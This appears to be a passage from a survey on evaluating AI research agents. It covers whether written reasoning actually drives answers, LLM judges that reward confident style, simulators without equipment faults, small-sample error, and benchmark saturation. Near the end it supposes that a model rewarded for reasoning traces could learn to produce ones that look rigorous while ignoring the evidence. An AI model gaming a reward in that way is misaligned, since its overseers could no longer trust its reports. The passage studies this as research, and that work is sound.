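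Another method is to plant a mistake in the reasoning and see whether it changes the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step of a correct solution, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, a small model, the planted error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. On the easy problems, the model mostly reached the right answer despite the error. This gives some hope that written reasoning affects the answer in research tasks, which are hard for most models, but the pattern may not hold for current models in long investigations.

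Ignoring a planted error can also be good judgement. In a test from *Project Ariadne* (2026), an agent had to accept a premise denying that humans are changing the climate, but it gave almost the same final answer as it had without the premise. The written premise clearly did not determine the answer, but a scientist should also resist a false premise.

To find out which steps mattered without planting anything, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had small models finish the same solution 50 times from each step. Two steps in one geometry solution read like routine self-checks, but one had no effect and the other raised the chance that the model would reach its final answer from about 52% to 94%. LLM judges that read the text picked out such steps better than a simple baseline, but scored far below the best score the data allowed. The method needs 5,000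 continuations for a solution with 100 steps, and an agent in a laboratory might have to repeat an experiment for each one.

For agents, altering the evidence is probably more practical than altering the text. If a simulator returns different measurements and the conclusion stays the same, the model did not base its conclusion on the measurements, even if its trace cites them. NewtonBench's altered laws already provide a somewhat similar test, since a model that submits the textbook formula has failed to follow its data.

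### Judges that reward fluent text

LLM judges can favour a paper for its confident tone rather than its science. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hesitant version of each of 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The hesitant versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, and the confident ones 0.8. Six LLM reviewers consistently favoured the confident versions. The hesitant versions scored somewhat lower on a check of factual consistency, so some of them may have weakened the claims themselves, and tone may not explain the whole effect.

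*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found a similar weakness in how models assess sources. A description that sounded methodical raised their trust, but replacing valid statistics with impossible ones changed the paper's measure of trust by no more than 0.03. Ten whole-number ratings cannot average 3.45, for example, because their average has at most one decimal place. Letting the models reason first did not help.

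The usual remedy is to have experts grade a sample and see whether the judge agrees with them. The results vary widely:

| Study | What the judge graded | Judge and experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) | School pupils' mathematics | At most 38% identical marks | 82% identical marks |
| *InsightPro* (2026) | Research ideas | Correlation of 0.59 | Correlation of 0.57 |
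| Huang and colleagues | Whether a submission was valid | Agreement of 0.82 | Agreement of 0.82 to 0.91 |

Mao and colleagues found that judges often gave credit for incomplete arguments. The same judges did better on solutions written by language models, which are more relevant to agents' traces. Even there, Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert mark only 68% of the time.

The judge in *InsightPro* was GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model. It agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another on every dimension except soundness, which matters most when grading reasoning. The correlation between experts was only 0.57, so a judge can match that level of agreement without being very reliable.

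LLM judges agree more closely with people when a rubric asks about something verifiable. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), agreement between judges and people was 88% as high as agreement among people on a verifiable rubric, compared with 58% and 66% on two subjective ones. The wording of the judge's prompt can also change the result. Jia and Mu asked a judge whether models that answered correctly despite a planted error had silently ignored the error or openly corrected it. The share labelled as silent ranged from 4% to 89% across four versions of the prompt. Jia and Mu therefore based their main conclusions on whether the final answer was wrong, which did not depend on the prompt.

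In the kinetics benchmark, how often chemists agreed with the judges also varied by skill, so a designer has to check the judges on each criterion separately. The designer could find out whether a judge is grading style by rewriting a sample of traces in a different tone, as Macharla Vasu and colleagues did with papers.

### What simulators leave out

Most iterative benchmarks use a simulator whose equipment never fails. Only one of the eight domains in Ríos-García and colleagues' study uses a live instrument, an atomic force microscope. The absence of equipment failures makes the benchmarks less realistic and also changes what counts as good reasoning.

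Suppose an agent gives its hypothesis a probability of 0.9, then gets a reading that the hypothesis rules out and its only rival predicts with certainty. In a perfect simulator, the hypothesis is refuted. If the equipment has a 5% chance of producing this reading by mistake when the hypothesis is true, the probability that it is true is

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.31

A good scientist would repeat the measurement. An agent trained on perfect simulators might give up the hypothesis immediately, and the benchmark would reward it for doing so.

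Many simulators, including the one in Causal Discovery Bench, also leave out hidden causes. Benchmark questions are nearly always answerable, while a real research question may rest on a false assumption or lack necessary information. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) gave reasoning models questions with a missing premise, such as how long a journey takes when the distance isn't given. Most of the models wrote early on that something might be missing, but they declined to answer only a small proportion of the questions. Newer models may do better.

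BioBasicsBench uses raw gels and photographs, GeneBench-Pro includes faulty data, and CausalGame has hidden causes and faulty measurements. A benchmark could also include some unanswerable questions and give full marks for explaining why they can't be answered.

### Small samples and sensitive scores

Long projects cost so much that researchers can run only a few. Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 for model calls on each project and tested their main agent on two. Repeating the same tasks helps less than one might expect. Suppose an agent's chance of success averages 50% but varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error of its score is then:

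| Design | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, once each | 20 | 11.2 points |
| 20 tasks, five times each | 100 | 7.8 points |
| 100 tasks, once each | 100 | 5.0 points |

For the same number of runs, adding new tasks gives a more precise score than repeating the same ones. But repeated trials are needed to tell whether an agent is reliable on a given task, so a good design usually includes both.

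Scores also depend on details that seem minor. Capping each data purchase tripled one agent's success rate in Causal Discovery Bench, and a scaffold raised GPT-5.5's success rate on DiscoverPhysics eightfold. But in Ríos-García and colleagues' study, the length of the tool descriptions accounted for 0.1% of the explained variance, even less than the choice of scaffold. Designers can't tell in advance which details will matter, so they have to vary them. Reporting success at several budgets, as OpenAI did for the unit distance problem, is more informative than reporting a single score.

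Comparing the agents with a conventional program on the same budget also shows how much of the score requires a language model. In the kinetics benchmark, a program that ran five well-spaced experiments, chosen without using any knowledge of chemistry, matched or beat most of the agents.

### Training for the test

An iterative benchmark can saturate like an exam, and may be easier to train for because a simulator can produce unlimited practice problems and grade them automatically. The best score on Terminal-Bench-Science more than doubled in about a month. The gain may well be real progress, but a public score can't show how much of it came from practice on similar tasks.

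Scoring the reasoning would not remove this problem. Ríos-García and colleagues suggest using their environments to train models to reason better, but a model rewarded for traces containing tests and revisions might learn to write such traces without letting the evidence affect its answer. Developers who train on one measure of reasoning need a different one to find out whether the training worked.

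The main defence is to keep some tasks out of developers' reach. Half of the worlds in DiscoverPhysics are private, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues used only reviewers whose training data ended before the conference made its decisions. Shadow evaluations go further by using questions from unpublished papers. These questions are hard to train for only until the papers come out, so the researchers have to keep finding new ones.
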